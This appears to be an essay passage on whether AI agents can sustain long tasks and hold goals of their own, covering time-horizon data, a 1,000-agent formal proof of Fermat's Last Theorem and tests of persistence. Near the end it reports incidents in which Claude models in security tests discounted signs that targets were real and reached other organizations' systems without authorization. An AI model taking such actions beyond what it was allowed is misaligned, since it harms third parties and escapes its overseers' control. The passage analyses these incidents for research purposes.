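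Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than forecasts based on METR's chart. For the leading models in September, Naam puts the extrapolated horizon at 80 percent success at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate from Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capability; METR did not measure it. Some tasks that staff give the models may also be impossible for anyone, which would make an 80 percent success rate very hard to reach at any task length.

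Based on the 46 percent figure, the halfway point for OpenAI's internal tasks is roughly two to four hours, compared with about a week for METR's. METR gives reasons to expect such a gap. Its horizons reflect what a newcomer to a project, not an experienced employee, could do in the time, and the agents it tests do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a test is run.

Models also did badly on METR's new tests of judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Scoring an argument doesn't take weeks, so doing it badly doesn't show that a model loses coherence over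 a long project. But an agent that judges its own results badly will also struggle to notice when a long project has gone wrong.

### A formal proof by a team of agents

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof written in Lean, so that a computer can check every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes that project and a second attempt with less help.

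| | First proof | Second proof |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Human direction during the work | One researcher | None |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform for formal proofs | A general-purpose database and Git |

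In the first project, Claude's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what had been done and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me fixed this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. An agent could look up in the graph which unproved statements were ready to work on, so it didn't have to remember the state of the whole project.

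For the second proof, one agent led and 999 helped. Each had its own isolated computer, a file editor, Lean and a library of formal mathematics. The agents used the database to claim tasks, leave notes for one another and record finished work. They submitted proofs through Git, a system that tracks changes to shared files, and a grader checked them.

By LeCun's formula, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 19 billion per token for two billion tokens to have a 90 percent chance of containing no fatal error. No language model is close to that accurate. The project could succeed because most errors weren't fatal. When Lean rejected a proof, the agent could try another, and the rejected one never entered the finished work. Errors in choosing what to prove are harder for Lean to catch, since it accepts any correct proof, even of a useless lemma.

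This is strong evidence against the claim that token-by-token output rules out long projects. It is weaker evidence about projects that can't be split up or have no reliable checker. Anthropic chose the task partly because it could be split up, and mathematicians already knew the theorem was true and how to prove it.

### How much the tools and people contribute

A critic can accept all this and still argue that the model only had to write short pieces, because the database served as memory, Lean found the mistakes and people supplied the plan. LeCun similarly excludes systems with added search from his claim about pure language models.

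The second Fermat proof answers part of this objection, because it was produced without the specialized platform or the researcher's direction. But Anthropic still gave the agents a partial plan. It supplied 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem, along with definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas already proved in the first project. The harness also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, about one every hour and a half, each encouraging it to keep going. The model, the number of agents and the scaffold all changed together, so comparing the two projects can't show which change made Prove2Me unnecessary.

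The reminders address a known weakness. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, includes advice on handling "caution that builds up" and cases where the model ends its turn before finishing the work. An agent that needs prompting to continue has not kept to its goal entirely on its own, although many human employees need such prompting too.

Agents also have trouble organizing themselves as equals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that they work well together when one can use another like a tool, with clear requests and replies. They do worse as long-lived peers with different goals and no one in charge. The Fermat team had a leader from the start, so it avoided the harder arrangement.

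Tools still depend on what the model writes, though. Lean can reject false proof steps, but the model has to propose the true ones. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens there are 10²⁰⁰ possible strings of 50 tokens, so a program that submitted random strings to Lean would never find an interesting proof. Likewise, a database stores an agent's notes but doesn't make useless ones useful. Controlled experiments could measure how much the model and the tools each contribute by changing one at a time.

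| Change | Keep the same | What a large fall in success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the agent's notes halfway through | Model, tools and task | The agent relied on the notes to stay on course |
| Use a weaker model | Scaffold, notes and checker | The tools can't make up for a weaker model |
| Remove the list of milestones | Model and tools | The agent relied on a plan that people supplied |
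| Remove the checker until the end | Model, notes and task | The agent can't find its own mistakes |

Some of these experiments have been run on a small scale. In the Hangman study by Baldelli and colleagues, models gave consistent answers far less often without their private reasoning. METR's measurements resemble the second row because the tasks stay largely the same as new models arrive, but the comparison isn't clean because METR adapts the scaffold to each model. When METR (2026) changed both its tasks and its testing software in January, the new estimates for 14 models mostly stayed within the old confidence intervals. This suggests the exact set-up matters less than the model, though the intervals are wide.

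*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write a chain of thought. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 could answer, with 50 percent reliability, questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The benchmarks differ from METR's tasks, so the gap between minutes on these benchmarks and days on METR's tasks doesn't exactly measure the effect of writing. But the gap is large enough to suggest that today's models owe most of their ability to do long tasks to the text they write as they work.

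That result supports LeCun's view that a single forward pass is limited in what it can do. But it counts against the claim that token-by-token output prevents long projects, because the agent produces its reasoning, plans and notes token by token. An agent that relies on this text can still complete a project, just as a mathematician who uses a notebook can still prove a theorem. The remaining objection applies only to what the network can do without such text.

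### Persistence when something gets in the way

MacDermott and colleagues' behavioural measure is a more demanding test of goal pursuit when the agent meets obstacles. Suppose a user asks for a chart of last year's rainfall and the weather service's website is down. One agent stops with an error message. Another looks for an archived copy, finds that December is missing, and gets that month's data from a second service. The second agent changes its steps at each obstacle but still produces the chart.

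Such persistence could also come from separate habits, since a model may have seen thousands of examples of people turning to an archive when a website fails. Persistence past an unfamiliar obstacle is therefore better evidence of goal pursuit than persistence past a common one. The behavioural measure doesn't distinguish between a stored goal and a large enough collection of habits, but the difference may not matter much for predicting what an agent will do next.

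Some of the clearest evidence of persistence comes from accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, without trying to hide what they did. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, but in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to do anything similar, so the result can't be used as a failure rate.

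In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discussed the three of these cases it had reported in July and another reported by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic attributed them partly to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A misconfiguration can't explain the institute's case, because the institute had deliberately given its model internet access.

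Goal pursuit is a natural explanation for why the models in the four incidents carried on despite signs that their targets were real. But a model that believed its instructions would also have carried on, because a good simulation looks real too. To tell the two explanations apart, one could show the same evidence to a copy of the model that has no task to finish, and ask it whether the target is real. If the copy recognizes real targets much more often, the task must have affected how the first model weighed the evidence.

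### Assigned tasks and goals of one's own

In all four cases, the models pursued a goal the testers had set, which fits LeCun's remark that agents do what people have asked them to do. But nobody had asked the models to enter a real organization's systems to achieve it. An agent can be dangerous without any goal of its own if it pursues an assigned one with too little regard for anything else.

If a deployed model had a lasting goal of its own, that goal would have to survive the end of a task. The model's parameters normally stay the same between conversations, and each new context starts without the old one unless the program running the model carries something over. The goal would therefore have to come from notes the agent keeps, or from a tendency that training built into the parameters and that reappears in every context.

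Reinforcement learning could give a model a lasting tendency to finish whatever task the user sets, but the outcome this tendency served would change with every task. To show a goal of its own, the model would have to steer unrelated tasks towards the same outcome when nothing in the context mentions it, even if the assigned work suffered. The four incidents don't show this. A more direct test is to cancel a task halfway through, because an agent whose only goal is to do what the user asks would then have no reason to continue.
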